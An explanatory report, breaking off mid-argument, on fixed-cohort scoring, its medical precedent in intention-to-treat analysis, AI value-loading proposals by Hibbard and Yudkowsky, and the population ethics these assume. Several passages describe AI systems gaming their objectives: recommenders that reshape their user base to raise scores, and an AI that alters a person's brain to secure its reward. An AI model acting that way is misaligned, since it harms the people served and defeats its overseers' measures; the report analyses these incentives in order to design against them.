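# Fixed-cohort scoring and the population ethics it assumes

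## What is fixed-cohort scoring, and what is it for?

Fixed-cohort scoring is a way of judging a service, a policy or an AI system by what happens to a particular list of people, called the *cohort*. An evaluator closes the list on a stated day, called the *freeze date*. After that, the score depends only on how those people fare, including any who later leave or die.

Fixed-cohort scoring addresses a weakness of ordinary averages. A school or recommendation system that reports the average outcome of its current users can raise that average without serving anyone better, simply by having different users. Medical statisticians met much the same problem in clinical trials in the 1950s, and their rule for dealing with it, intention to treat, is the closest precedent for a fixed cohort. A fixed cohort also leaves out everyone who comes into existence after its list closes. Philosophers disagree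 about how to value outcomes in which different people exist, so anyone who adopts fixed-cohort scoring also adopts an answer to that question.

An *outcome* is a way things could turn out. A person's *well-being level* in an outcome is a number for how good or bad that outcome is for them. In *Population axiology*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves notes that nearly all the literature describes an outcome by listing who exists in it and at what level. Other values, such as whether people get what they deserve, may also matter, but philosophers usually hold them constant. For averages to mean anything, differences in level must be comparable, so that a rise from 2 to 4 is as large as a rise from 4 to 6.

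The *served-population average* is the average level of everyone the service is serving at the time of scoring. A *selection incentive* is a gain in score that comes from changing who counts rather than from making anyone better off.

### Ten people and three options

Suppose a service has ten users, eight at level 6 and two at level 2. Their average is (8 × 6 + 2 × 2) / 10, or 5.2. The managers have three options. *Help* raises the two worst-off users from 2 to 4. *Drop* lets those two die. *Add* leaves all ten as they are and creates ten new beings at level 9, whom the service also serves.

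The served-population average is 56 / 10 = 5.6 under Help, 48 / 8 = 6.0 under Drop, and (52 + 90) / 20 = 7.1 under Add. Drop removes the two people with low scores from both the total and the count. Help ranks last, even though it is the only option that benefits any of the ten.

In general, if n people have an average of m, removing k people at level w changes the average by k(m − w) / (n − k), and adding k people at level w changes it by k(w − m) / (n + k). Losing any below-average user therefore raises the average, as does gaining any above-average newcomer. These effects can be substantial compared with the gain from making existing users better off. In the example, Help would have to lift the two worst-off users to 6 to match Drop, and to 11.5, well above anyone else, to match Add.

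Fixed-cohort scoring holds the list and the divisor still. If the cohort has n members at the freeze date, and w₁(x), w₂(x) and so on are their levels in outcome x, the score is

S(x) = (w₁(x) + w₂(x) + … + wₙ(x)) / n

With death counted as 0, the options now look like this:

| Option | Who is alive afterwards | Served-population average | Fixed-cohort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | eight at 6, two at 2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
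| Help | eight at 6, two at 4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Drop | eight at 6 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Add | eight at 6, two at 2, ten at 9 | 7.1 | 5.2 |

Help now ranks first, and Drop has fallen below doing nothing. The score can change only if a cohort member's well-being changes, and each additional unit of well-being raises the score by 1/n, whichever member gets it.

Scoring death as 0 is a convention, and part of the result depends on it. If death counts as d instead, Drop scores 4.8 + 0.2d, which is below "No change" when d is less than 2 and below Help when d is less than 4. Population ethicists usually put zero at the point where a life stops being worth living. On that scale, a person at level 2 loses something by dying, and the score counts that loss. The same convention means that the score would rise if a cohort member whose level was below zero died.

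### The precedent in medicine

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, so that the groups differ only by luck before treatment starts. Some patients then die before their operation, refuse the drug, switch to the other treatment or move away. In an intention-to-treat analysis, the researchers still analyse every patient in the group they were originally assigned to.

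*Trial analysis by treatment allocated or by treatment received?* (Chalmers, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) traces the principle to a conference in Vienna in March 1959, where the statistician Peter Armitage asked the audience to imagine a comparison of surgery with radiotherapy for a cancer. Once surgeons start operating, they will find that some of their patients are inoperable, but similar patients in the radiotherapy group will probably go unnoticed. If the researchers leave out the patients found to be inoperable, they remove the most severely ill from the surgery group only, and surgery looks better than it is. Armitage's second argument matters more for scoring a service. Doctors actually choose between two policies, "try surgery if possible" and "use radiotherapy", so the results of the first policy include what happens to patients who turn out to be unable to have surgery.

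A trial of coronary bypass surgery shows how much the choice of analysis can matter. Within two years, 29 of the 373 patients allocated to medical treatment had died (7.8%), compared with 21 of the 395 allocated to surgery (5.3%). If the treatments were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in six (p = 0.17). When the analysis includes only patients who received the treatment they were allocated, the rates become 8.4% and 4.1%, and the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018). The gap widened without surgery saving any more patients, because the restriction removed 26 patients from the surgical group, six of whom had died (23%), and 50 from the medical group, two of whom had died (4%).

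Deaths before the operation can produce this effect by themselves. *What is meant by intention to treat analysis?* (Hollis and Campbell, 1999) describes a trial for stable angina in which some patients allocated to surgery died while waiting for it. Unless the analysis counts those deaths in the surgery group, the group's mortality looks falsely low. This is an unintended form of Drop. Patients who switch treatments cause a similar problem. In a Brazilian trial of two kinds of breathing support, 117 of 1,766 patients switched, and *Why intention-to-treat matters* (Ferreira and Tanni, 2026) points out that many such patients switch because they are getting worse. Excluding them leaves a healthier group.

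Chalmers and colleagues quote one critic of the principle, Richard Feinman, who asked why anyone would include people "who are not in the experiment". A manager could fairly ask the same about former users of a service. The reason to include them is that the treatment, or the service, may be why they are no longer there.

Chaplin and Dwan (2024), in *Intention‐to‐treat analyses and missing outcome data*, split intention-to-treat analysis into two requirements: analyse people as assigned, and measure the outcome for everyone. They add that researchers disagree about whether the name covers both. Fixed-cohort scoring needs both, and the second takes more work. A person who has died gets a 0 by convention, but a person who has left still has a level that someone has to measure. Trial statisticians can fill gaps with estimates, but the guideline *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns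 that this guarantees freedom from bias only under strong assumptions about the missing data.

### From trials to schools and AI systems

Outside trials, the same mistake is usually a badly chosen denominator. Wilkinson and Stocking (2021), in *Study design flaws and statistical challenges in evaluating fertility treatments*, give the example of genetic testing of embryos before transfer to the womb. Testing can look superior if clinics report live births per embryo transfer, but not if they report them per treatment cycle started, because testing makes a patient less likely to reach a transfer. A treatment could score well per transfer just by making transfers harder to get. They advise avoiding any denominator that depends on events after treatment begins. In this report's terms, the freeze date has to come before the service can influence who is on the list.

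English school league tables have a late freeze date. Under the Department for Education's *Pupils included in KS4 performance data*, a state school's 2026 results cover the pupils on its Year 11 roll at the census of 15 January 2026, a few months before the exams. A pupil who left the previous autumn does not count. In *Who's left?* (Nye, 2018), the research group FFT Education Datalab looked for such pupils in national records. It estimated that 6,200 to 7,700 pupils in one year group were still in England but had either taken no exams at 16 or not counted in the league tables. The researchers suspected that schools had eased some of them out to protect their results, a practice known as off-rolling, but did not think the data could show how many. When they reweighted results by the time each pupil had spent at each school, including pupils who had left, some schools did better, others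 did worse, and sponsored academies as a group did worse.

For AI systems, the clearest statement of the problem comes from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They consider a system that recommends content and is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between whether such an incentive exists and whether a system learns to act on it. In their simple test problems, systems trained by ordinary methods did not act on the incentive. When they added an outer loop of training, which repeatedly replaced the weakest systems in a population with copies of the strongest, the systems often did. In a simulated news recommender, systems trained that way changed the user base more for the same level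 of performance. So a score with a selection incentive may do no harm for years, then start to do harm after a change in training that nobody thought of as a change to the goal.

Sometimes a system loses users without any such learning. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) describes earlier work on systems trained for the best average performance. These systems can be accurate overall but poor for minority groups, who then leave. After they leave, the served-population average no longer includes their bad experience.

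Unlike a medical trial, a fixed-cohort score usually has no comparison group, so a rise in S over a year does not show that the service caused it. If the well-being levels in S come from people's own reports, S could also drift because people's standards change, even if the cohort stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that verdicts on unchanged language models grew steadily harsher from 2023 to 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors judge the models' answers. The same raters grew harsher over time, so the arrival of new raters does not fully explain the trend.

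### What a fixed list leaves open

A *population axiology* is a ranking of outcomes as better or worse that includes outcomes with different people or different numbers of people. The two simplest are the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, and the average view, which ranks them by the mean. When every outcome being compared has the same population, both views give the same ranking. Greaves concludes from this that a ranking for fixed populations does not settle how to rank outcomes when the population varies.

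In this literature the population of an outcome is everyone who ever lives in it, not everyone alive on some later date. In the ten-person example, the two people who die under Drop have still lived, so Drop does not change the population. If the numbers in the table give each person's level in the whole outcome, the total view puts Drop at 48 against 52 for no change, and the average view, properly applied, puts it at 4.8 against 5.2. Both agree with S, and the 6.0 was a miscount by any of these standards.

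The three rules disagree about Add. With the ten newcomers at level 9, the total view ranks Add above no change (142 to 52), as does the average view (7.1 to 5.2), while S gives a tie. If the newcomers are at level 3 instead, the total view still ranks Add higher (82 to 52), the average view ranks it lower (4.1 to 5.2), and S still gives a tie. The case against Drop cannot decide between the rules, since all three reject Drop.

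Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, sorted choices by this kind of difference, and Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, gave an imagined case of each:

- **Same people.** Ruth is pregnant, and a painless treatment would let her child live to eighty instead of forty. The same people exist whatever she does.
- **Same number, different people.** Clare can conceive now, and the child will live to forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty.
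- **Different numbers.** Any child of Sarah's would live to forty, and she must decide whether to have one.

Help and Drop belong with Ruth's choice, and Add belongs with Sarah's. A same-people choice can affect people who are not yet alive. In Parfit's example, someone leaves broken glass in a wood, and it wounds a child a hundred years later. If the child would have existed anyway, this is a same-people choice, although no list drawn up today could include the child.

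A designer has good reason not to reward Add just for raising an average. *Population Ethics*, an introductory essay, gives an extreme case: starting from one person in excruciating pain, the average view counts it as an improvement to create a million more people whose pain is very slightly milder. This is an objection to averaging, and it doesn't show that ten new lives at level 9 are worth nothing. Yet S gives those lives no value, since Add and no change both score 5.2. Someone who only wanted to stop a service from padding its figures would welcome this tie. It is a much stronger claim that the two outcomes are equally good for the world. Some people who hold what philosophers call person-affecting views accept that claim, but the total and average views both contradict it.

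## Which AI proposals fix in advance the people who count?

Some designs for very powerful AI systems fix the list of people who count on the day the system starts work. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives an explicit formula and fixes the list for the reason shown in the Add example, that a system able to add people to its own average would have a motive to create people who are easy to satisfy. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had earlier based a different design on the humans now alive, mainly out of fairness and caution. In both designs the list determines whose values guide the system, which is different from scoring how those people fare.

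### Hibbard's averaged utility function

Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes a system built in two stages. The first stage observes people for a period that the designers choose and builds a statistical model of them and their surroundings. The second stage uses that model to choose actions in the world. The cohort, D, is the set of humans who exist when the second stage starts, so that moment is its freeze date. The designers can compile D as a list.

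To choose between possible futures, the system needs a number for each one. In Hibbard's first version, it runs a possible future z inside the model, asks the simulated version of each person in D to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1, and averages the answers:

U(z) = (u₁(z) + u₂(z) + … + uₙ(z)) / n

Here n is the number of people in D and u₁(z) is the rating that person 1 would give in that future. The model is probabilistic, so a simulated person may answer differently on different runs, and each u is the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probability. Parents or guardians answer for young children. Apart from the 0-to-1 scale, this is fixed-cohort scoring that measures well-being by self-report.

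Hibbard gives up this version because the system could get high ratings by changing the people who give them. The book describes an AI that gets its reward by helping someone, then operates on that person's brain so that the reward arrives whether it helps or not. Hibbard's earlier proposal, from 2001, would have rewarded an AI for signs of happiness in people's faces and voices, and it had the same flaw.

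The repair is to take the ratings from people as they are at the start. Within the model, the system lets each present person explore an interactive picture of the future z, and then asks for a rating. If v₁(z) is the rating person 1 would give now to that future, the formula becomes:

V(z) = (v₁(z) + v₂(z) + … + vₙ(z)) / n

Operating on someone's brain next year does not change how that person would rate the operation today.

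Hibbard keeps D fixed for a similar reason. If newcomers could also give ratings, the system could create contented raters instead of altering the existing ones.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 1 gives each person the same maximum influence, which Hibbard compares to "one person, one vote". He concedes that nobody has a rigorous basis for adding up different people's subjective ratings. But a powerful system that could not combine them would have to follow one person's values, making that person a dictator.

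Hibbard's final formula passes each rating through a curve that rises more steeply at the bottom than at the top, then averages the results. This is a compromise between a plain average and a strict version of the philosopher John Rawls's idea that social and economic inequalities should benefit the worst off. The strict version would score each future by the lowest rating anyone in D gives it, so the system would help only the least contented person, who might be impossible to console. Hibbard does not specify a particular curve. With f(v) = (3v − v²) / 2, for example, raising one person's rating from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 0.26 to the sum, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.14. The formula therefore gives priority to the dissatisfied members of D but does nothing for anyone outside D.

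### What happens when a member dies

If the model predicts that a member of D will be dead when the system consults their values, Hibbard gives them a rating of 0 and leaves them in D. Removing them would bring back the incentive in the Drop example.

Unlike levels in S, ratings on Hibbard's scale cannot fall below 0, so replacing a living member's rating with a dead member's never raises the average. The drawback is that the scale cannot represent anything worse than death.

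The rule also covers fewer cases than it seems to. V uses the values people hold at the start, when they are all alive, so a plan that would kill somebody next year does not trigger the zero. Instead, that person as they are today rates a future in which they are dead, and they might rate it well above 0 if, for instance, their children are safe in it. The zero matters when the system looks ahead to a later time when it will consult people's values again, which a more general version of the formula allows.

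Death is a bigger problem if the lowest rating determines the score. A single death would set the minimum to 0, and the system could never raise it again. Removing the dead person from the calculation, or crediting them with more than their last rating, could reward the system for killing the least contented person. Hibbard gives this as one reason for preferring the curved average.

### Whose welfare counts, and whose values count

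S uses the list of people to decide whose lives to measure. A cohort member's concern for strangers, however deep, affects S only if it changes how that member's own life goes. V uses the list to decide whom to ask about the future, and the system then follows their views.

Hibbard does not fully separate these two uses. The notation ties each rating to a person's own history of interactions with the world, and the chapter provisionally treats ratings as a measure of well-being, while noting that they are subjective. But the procedure has people explore the simulated world and assign it a value. A rater could reasonably rate either their own well-being or the world as a whole, and the choice matters a great deal for anyone outside D.

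Suppose D has ten members, who in some future live as they would have anyway, while a million later beings also exist and live well. If the members rate only their own lives, V does not change, just as S did not change under Add. If they rate the world, and four of the ten rate this one 0.1 higher because they are glad the others exist, V rises by 0.04. If the million are instead in agony and no member of D minds, V does not fall.

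When members of D rate the world, the well-being of later beings counts only to the extent that the members care about those beings. The members also have to notice them, and in Hibbard's procedure raters explore only a short stretch of time at the end of the simulated future.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal also consults people, but it does not take their present opinions as final. In the essay's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition*, Yudkowsky's term for what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. *Coherent extrapolated volition* applies this idea to humanity. The system works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had developed further together. It then acts where those wishes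 agree.

Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so agreement in his proposal is not a majority vote. He also suggests that blocking something should take less agreement than bringing it about.

The procedure first consults "humanity's billions as they exist today". Their extrapolated wishes may then change the procedure, including who takes part, and Yudkowsky suggests chimpanzees as possible additions. He values the trillions or more of lives that the future might hold, and grants that they may seem to outweigh the six billion people alive when he wrote. But he says that those six billion "carry the seed complexity" from which later values will grow, and that at least some of the key decisions are rightfully theirs.

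Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online reference entry, defends the choice of living humans against several wider groups. It gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals:

- The programmers could be wrong that mammals matter morally. If people would conclude on reflection that mammals do matter, the procedure will protect them anyway, whereas building them in from the start could make a mistake permanent.
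- The extrapolated wishes of animals might be very strange, and people might regret having included them.
- People disagree about animals, so those who care about them should spend some of their own share of influence on protecting them.

The dead are a harder case, because their values are human and some of them contributed to the field. Arbital defends "the people who are still alive" as a simple boundary that people can agree on without conflict, because it is obvious and includes everyone in the current political process. The living can still decide to include the dead, who cannot object in the meantime.

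Small children and uncontacted tribes cannot complain either, yet Arbital includes them. It argues that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring powerless dead ones, that relatives might take offence, and that these people will be present in the future that the system shapes. The last reason also applies to a child born the day after the system starts. A commenter on the entry lists other possible starting groups, including all humans who have ever lived and the people of future generations, and argues that none of them is beyond dispute.

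Hibbard closes the list so that the system cannot improve its score by adding people to it, whereas Arbital's list is meant to be one that people will accept without fighting over who controls the system.

### Hubinger's objection and the timestamp reply

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, doubts that a list of the living meets that aim. In *evhub's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Hubinger points out that people can manipulate the set of living humans, for example by trying to extend the lives only of those whose values they like. The worry in Hibbard's case was that the AI system would choose its own raters, whereas here people would choose them before the system started. The objection also covers chance, since the system would not consult someone who died last month or will be born next month, though that timing seems morally irrelevant.

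Martin Randall replied in the same thread that people already have ways to change who is alive, such as war and murder, and that evil people already have reasons to use them. Randall then suggested basing the procedure on the people alive at a specific timestamp, partly because a procedure that has to recalculate as people are born, mature and die might never settle on an answer. Randall also expected members' preferences about past and future people to prevent radical injustice.

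A timestamp addresses Hubinger's first point only if the moment has passed before people know that it matters. If a government announced that the list would close next New Year's Day, people could affect who was on it until then. A timestamp also leaves membership partly to chance, since it would exclude a child born one minute too late unless the members later chose to let that child in.

evhub prefers to work in two steps. The extrapolated wishes of present people would first decide only what kinds of being count as human, and the system would then consult that whole class, whether or not its members are alive now. Another commenter, Max H, would start with roughly all living humans above some threshold of development, and let their extrapolated wishes expand or shrink the group. Later beings could have a say of their own under either plan. Max H's plan, however, requires the starting group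 to admit them, and Hubinger's requires present people to define "human" broadly enough.

Elsewhere in evhub's thread, in an argument about whether capitalism could work once AI does most of the labour, a commenter proposes using a fixed list of people to divide property. The rights to other galaxies would be split equally among, for example, the humans existing in 2023, who could then trade them. Later beings would start with nothing and depend on what the owners gave, left or sold to them. The commenter guesses that this would be five or ten times worse than the best possible approach, but not clearly catastrophic.

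In the same thread, Vanessa Kosoy defends favouring people who exist now when dividing resources. Kosoy thinks it is rational for present people to pursue their own goals, and that anyone who wants more for future people should provide it from their own share. Another commenter answers that people who did not know whether they would be born early or late would not agree to give everything to the early ones. Kosoy refuses to reason from behind that "veil of ignorance", partly because early and late people may differ in important ways. Kosoy's position goes further than Hibbard's argument for a fixed list, which rests only on the claim that an open list would give the system an incentive to create easily satisfied people.

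### How later beings drop out

| Proposal | What the list settles | What excludes later beings | How they can still affect the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-cohort scoring | whose well-being counts | the sum has no term for them | by making a cohort member's life better or worse |
| Hibbard's formula | whose ratings count | they give no rating | through members' ratings, or by joining D if members later agree |
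| Coherent extrapolated volition | whose wishes the system extrapolates | the starting group leaves them out | through living people's wishes, or if those people widen the group |
| Equal shares for the humans of 2023 | who owns resources | they receive no share at the start | through trade, gifts and inheritance |

Each of Hibbard's two restrictions is enough to exclude later beings. Even if D admitted later beings, someone who does not exist yet has no present values for the system to consult. The 0-to-1 scale, the extra weight for low ratings and the death rule exclude nobody. In coherent extrapolated volition, only the choice of starting group excludes later beings. Extrapolation may even help them, if people would care about them more after learning and thinking more.

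How far that concern protects outsiders depends partly on how the system combines people's wishes. According to Arbital, a small minority who strongly oppose cruelty to animals would probably be able to prevent it, because most people would gain little from it. But bargaining rules that give such minorities power can also help malicious ones. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting this problem in one such rule, which puts a randomly chosen person in charge if negotiations fail. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. A 1% chance of that hell cancels out the value of the best future, so the malicious minority could demand control of everything in return for doing no harm.

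Yudkowsky had already described a worse case in 2004, in which perhaps 80% of people would remain selfish however much they learned and reflected. They might vote for a rule that lets anyone with computing power use it as they like, including to create innocent sentient beings and torture them. The rule would pass because it would disadvantage none of the voters except the minority who care about fairness. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility" but declines to build in a ban, because he thinks programmers who fix the result in advance are taking over the world. Instead, the programmers could refuse to run the system, or appoint a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no.

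Arbital proposes a more elaborate check for the same problem. The system would first work out the extrapolated wishes of everyone alive. It would then work out those of the people who contributed to the project, who could accept or reject the first result. If they rejected it, the system would repeat the first calculation without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors would vote again, and a second rejection would shut the system down. The beings at risk of torture would have no vote, so their safety would depend on the contributors' concern for them.

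## Why does a fixed cohort amount to a person-affecting view?

Fixed-cohort scoring has no term for later beings, so it can rank one outcome above another only if someone in the cohort is better off. That makes it a strict form of the *narrow person-affecting principle*, which holds that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for at least one particular person.

### The derivation

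Take two outcomes, x and y, and a cohort of n people who are all alive on the freeze date.

1. Suppose every member's level is the same in x as in y. S depends only on those levels, so S(x) = S(y). As with Add in the ten-person example, later beings cannot break the tie, however many there are and however well or badly they live.
2. Suppose instead that S(x) is higher than S(y). Then the differences w₁(x) − w₁(y), w₂(x) − w₂(y) and so on add up to more than zero. At least one of them must be positive, and the member it belongs to is better off in x.

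If a higher score means a better outcome, step 2 is the narrow principle. Adler (2024) states this principle formally in *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*: if x is morally better than y, at least one person is better off in x than in y.

The proof works for any score that depends only on members' levels and never falls when one of them rises, such as a plain average or the level of the worst-off member. It does assume that any two levels can be compared. Adler points out that the principle can fail if some lives are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to others, but a numerical score rules this out.

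Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, uses "person-affecting view" for views on which the moral importance of people's welfare depends on when they exist, or on whether they exist anyway, and S fits that definition. Other writers use the phrase for any view that satisfies the narrow principle. By their definition even the total view could qualify, if existing can be better for a person than never existing. So a view can satisfy the principle and still count later beings, whom S leaves out because its list is closed.

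### Stricter than the principle

S counts only gains to people on the list, while the narrow principle counts a gain to anybody, including someone born a hundred years from now.

Parfit's example of broken glass in a wood shows how S differs from the narrow principle. Suppose a child who may step on the glass will exist whatever happens, and will live at level 8 if someone clears it away and at level 5 if nobody does. Clearing the glass is better for the child, so the narrow principle allows us to call it the better outcome. S ranks the two outcomes equally because the child is not in the cohort. If clearing the glass lowers one cohort member's well-being by a tenth of a unit, S ranks leaving it higher, even if a million children will walk through the wood.

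A cohort may also exclude people who are already alive. For example, a hospital that scores only a fixed list of patients does not count benefits to the people next door.

Every member of the closed list exists on the freeze date, and nothing that happens later can change that. S can therefore be applied without settling whether existing is better for a member than never existing, a question on which other person-affecting views differ.

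### Freeze rules and the views they match

Philosophers have named several ways of drawing up the list. Thornley sorts these views by which people they treat as "extra", meaning people whose welfare does not matter in the same way as everyone else's. The table shows who remains on the list under each view.

| Who counts | Matching view | Can a designer fix the list in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | Presentism | Yes, with a census on the freeze date |
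| People who will exist under every option | Necessitarianism | Only by knowing all the options, and who would exist under each |
| People who will in fact exist | Actualism | No, because the list depends on what the system does |
| People who exist in both of two compared outcomes | Comparativism | No, because each pair of outcomes has its own list |

On the freeze date, a fixed cohort of everyone alive includes the same people that presentism counts. Ten years later, presentism also counts the children born since, while the fixed cohort still leaves them out. Greaves finds few, if any, serious defenders of presentism, and gives an example against it in which two possible futures contain equally many people, none of them alive yet. Everyone has a blissful life in one future and a hellish life in the other. Presentism ranks the two futures as equally good, and so does S.

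Under necessitarianism, the child in the wood would count, but the list of people who count can change when a new option appears. Greaves describes a case with this structure, presented here with numbers added. Under option A, Xavier has a welfare of 6 and Yolanda has 1. Under option B, Xavier has 5 and Yolanda has 9. If these are the only options, both people count and B wins by 14 to 7. If we add a third option under which Yolanda never exists, she no longer counts, and A beats B because Xavier is one unit better off under A. A designer would therefore have to foresee every option before closing the list.

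The necessitarian list also shrinks over long periods. Parfit observes that most choices between policies change the details of people's lives, and therefore which children they conceive, and that these effects spread. Few of the people living two centuries from now would exist under every option, so the list ends up nearly the same as a list of people alive today.

Actualism has a different problem, which Greaves illustrates with a blissful future and a mediocre one, again containing different people. Under actualism, whichever future comes about was the better one. A system that could choose between them would also be choosing who was on its list, which an early freeze date was meant to prevent.

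Comparativism can't score a single outcome on its own, because who counts depends on which other outcome it is compared with. This leads to a contradiction once there are three outcomes.

### Adding Cara

Outcome A contains only the cohort. Outcome B contains the same people at the same levels, plus a new person, Cara, at level 2. Outcome C is the same as B except that Cara is at level 8.

Under comparativism, only people who exist in both outcomes count. Cara does not exist in A, so A is exactly as good as B and exactly as good as C. Cara exists in both B and C and is better off in C, so C is better than B. But if B and C are both exactly as good as A, they must be exactly as good as each other.

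In *The Value of a Person* (Broome and Morton, 1994), John Broome opens a debate on this problem and Adam Morton replies. Broome calls the comparativist rule the *constituency principle* and uses a case like Cara's to argue that it is false. One possible defence of the rule, based on the philosopher Larry Temkin's work, is that "better than" need not carry over from one pair to the next, because different considerations may matter in different comparisons. Broome answers that "better" is the comparative of "good", as "heavier" is of "heavy", and comparatives always carry over.

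A fixed cohort avoids the contradiction by scoring all three outcomes equally. S assigns one number to each outcome, so its rankings cannot be cyclic. However, S does not count Cara's gain of six units between B and C, although the same people exist in both and nobody else is affected. Even if Cara is certain to be born, S ranks a life at level 8 no higher for her than a life at level 2.

The case brings three attractive claims into conflict:

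- Adding Cara leaves the outcome exactly as good as before, whether she is at 2 or at 8.
- If two outcomes are each exactly as good as a third, they are as good as each other.
- It is better for Cara to be at 8 than at 2, if nobody else is affected.

Comparativism gives up the second claim and fixed-cohort scoring gives up the third. Broome gives up the first.

### Broome on the neutrality of adding people

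Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls the idea behind the first claim the "intuition of neutrality". Most people, including Broome, feel that improving existing people's lives is good but that adding someone is in itself neither good nor bad, at least across a wide range of levels of wellbeing between a bad life and a very good one. The Cara case shows that if neutral means "exactly as good", there can be at most one neutral level. Adding someone above that level makes the world better, and adding someone below it makes it worse.

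Neutrality could mean something weaker, that adding Cara makes the world neither better nor worse, but not exactly as good either. The usual comparison is with Sartre's student, who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French. Neither option seems better, yet they hardly seem equal. On this view, C can be better than B even though neither is better or worse than A.

Broome objects that neutrality of this kind is "greedy", meaning that it can cancel out real harms. Suppose that in A, a cohort member called Ben is at 8 and Cara does not exist. In B, Ben is still at 8 and Cara is at 2. In a new outcome, D, Ben is at 6 and Cara is at 7. D seems better than B, since the same two people have more well-being in total and share it more equally. If B is no worse than A, then D is no worse than A either. Yet moving from A to D harms Ben and adds Cara, which is supposedly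 neutral, so the move should be bad overall.

Broome thinks this makes the intuition useless where people most rely on it. Climate change will kill many people and will also change the size of the population. If the population change is neutral in the greedy sense, it will probably cancel out the badness of the deaths and make climate change neutral overall, which Broome considers absurd.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, replies that greediness is acceptable. On his view, two outcomes can be impossible to rank because it is permissible to prefer either one, and a harm to Ben need not settle which preference is right. Morton also treats outcomes with different people as incomparable, at least to begin with. A single-number score cannot represent this incomparability, because either two scores are equal or one is higher.

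S is not greedy, because Ben's loss lowers D's score below A's and Cara's arrival does not offset it. But S also ranks D below B, even though the same people exist in both. It keeps Cara's existence neutral only by giving her no weight once she exists.

The economist Partha Dasgupta proposed something close to this, and Broome and Morton discuss it. In Dasgupta's theory, each population has its own ranking of outcomes, which gives its members' well-being more weight than outsiders'. If outsiders have zero weight, that ranking is S. Broome accepts that a community might be justified in giving outsiders less weight, but finds it "most implausible" that giving them none could be justified.

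In one of Broome's examples, parents with one child are considering a second. If they don't have another, the first child will be at level 5. If they do, they can favour the first child, leaving the two at 6 and 1, or share equally, leaving both at 4. If the cohort includes only the first child, the split of 6 and 1 scores highest. Dasgupta avoids this result by having the parents first choose between the two options that contain both children. They pick equal sharing, which has the larger total, and then compare it with having no second child, using the present family's weights. If those weights give outsiders zero, the parents have no second child. S lacks this first step, so it ranks having the second child and neglecting it highest.

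### Parfit's case against narrow principles

Parfit attacks the narrow principle more directly. He imagines that everyone could live for a thousand years, but only in a way that left them unable to have children. Everyone chooses this, and human history ends when they die. Nobody who ever exists is worse off, so the principle implies that this outcome cannot be worse than one in which humanity continues. Parfit calls principles of this kind "deeply mistaken", given what later generations might achieve over millions of years. If the cohort is everyone now alive, S goes further and ranks this outcome as better, because every member gains.

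Some philosophers retreat to a weaker principle, on which an outcome is in one way worse if it is worse for people. Parfit thinks this fails too. In one possible outcome, Mary lives to 70 and Kate to 50. In another, Kate lives to 60 and Ruth to 25, and Mary never exists. Only Kate exists in both, so if nothing else matters, the weaker principle makes the first outcome worse. Parfit considers it an obvious mistake to ignore the difference between Mary's seventy years and Ruth's twenty-five. A score with only Kate on its list makes the same mistake. (Cases in which a choice changes who will be born raise further difficulties, known as the non-identity problem.)

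Another of Parfit's cases bears on the freeze date. Either Jack lives to 70 and is followed by Jane, who lives to 80, or Jack lives to 71 and is followed by Sally, who lives to 60. Parfit thinks that, before any of them exists, the first outcome is clearly better. He insists that it is still better when Jack is 70 and about to die, even though it may then seem right to give him the extra year, because the goodness of an outcome does not depend on when someone compares it with another.

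The ranking that S gives depends on the freeze date. If the list is frozen before Jack's birth, none of the three people is on it and the outcomes tie. If it is frozen when Jack is 70, the second outcome scores one year higher. The facts about the three lives are the same on both dates, so if Parfit is right, S cannot measure how good outcomes are.

Parfit allows that we may be right to help people who exist now even when that makes things go worse overall, much as parents may be right to save their own child rather than several strangers. S could then be read as expressing whom its user has a duty to help, rather than as ranking outcomes by value. But Parfit warns that if each generation favours the people then alive, the generations together may "wreck the Earth".

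### Adler's defence

The philosopher and legal scholar Matthew Adler thinks the narrow principle deserves a better reputation. His theory compares two outcomes by what each person gains or loses between them. Each person has a claim in favour of whichever outcome is better for them, and the balance of claims determines which outcome is better.

The ranking then depends on who has a claim. Adler gives one to every person who exists in either outcome, which requires comparing a life with never having lived. The theory makes this comparison using a life that is exactly as good for a person as not existing, usually set at level 0. Cara then has a claim of size 2 for B over A, 8 for C over A, and 6 for C over B. C is therefore best, B second and A last, with no contradiction.

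Many philosophers reject the comparison. They argue that if existing is better for Cara, then not existing would be worse for her, but there would be no Cara for it to be worse for. Adler finds a reply by Gustaf Arrhenius, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Nils Holtug persuasive. They reply that if Cara exists, existing is better for her than not existing, and that this is consistent with nothing being better or worse for her if she does not exist. Adler considers this plausible enough to build on, but doesn't claim to have settled the dispute.

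The resulting theory conflicts with a fixed cohort in several ways. Suppose Dan is on the list and Eve is a later being who will exist whatever happens:

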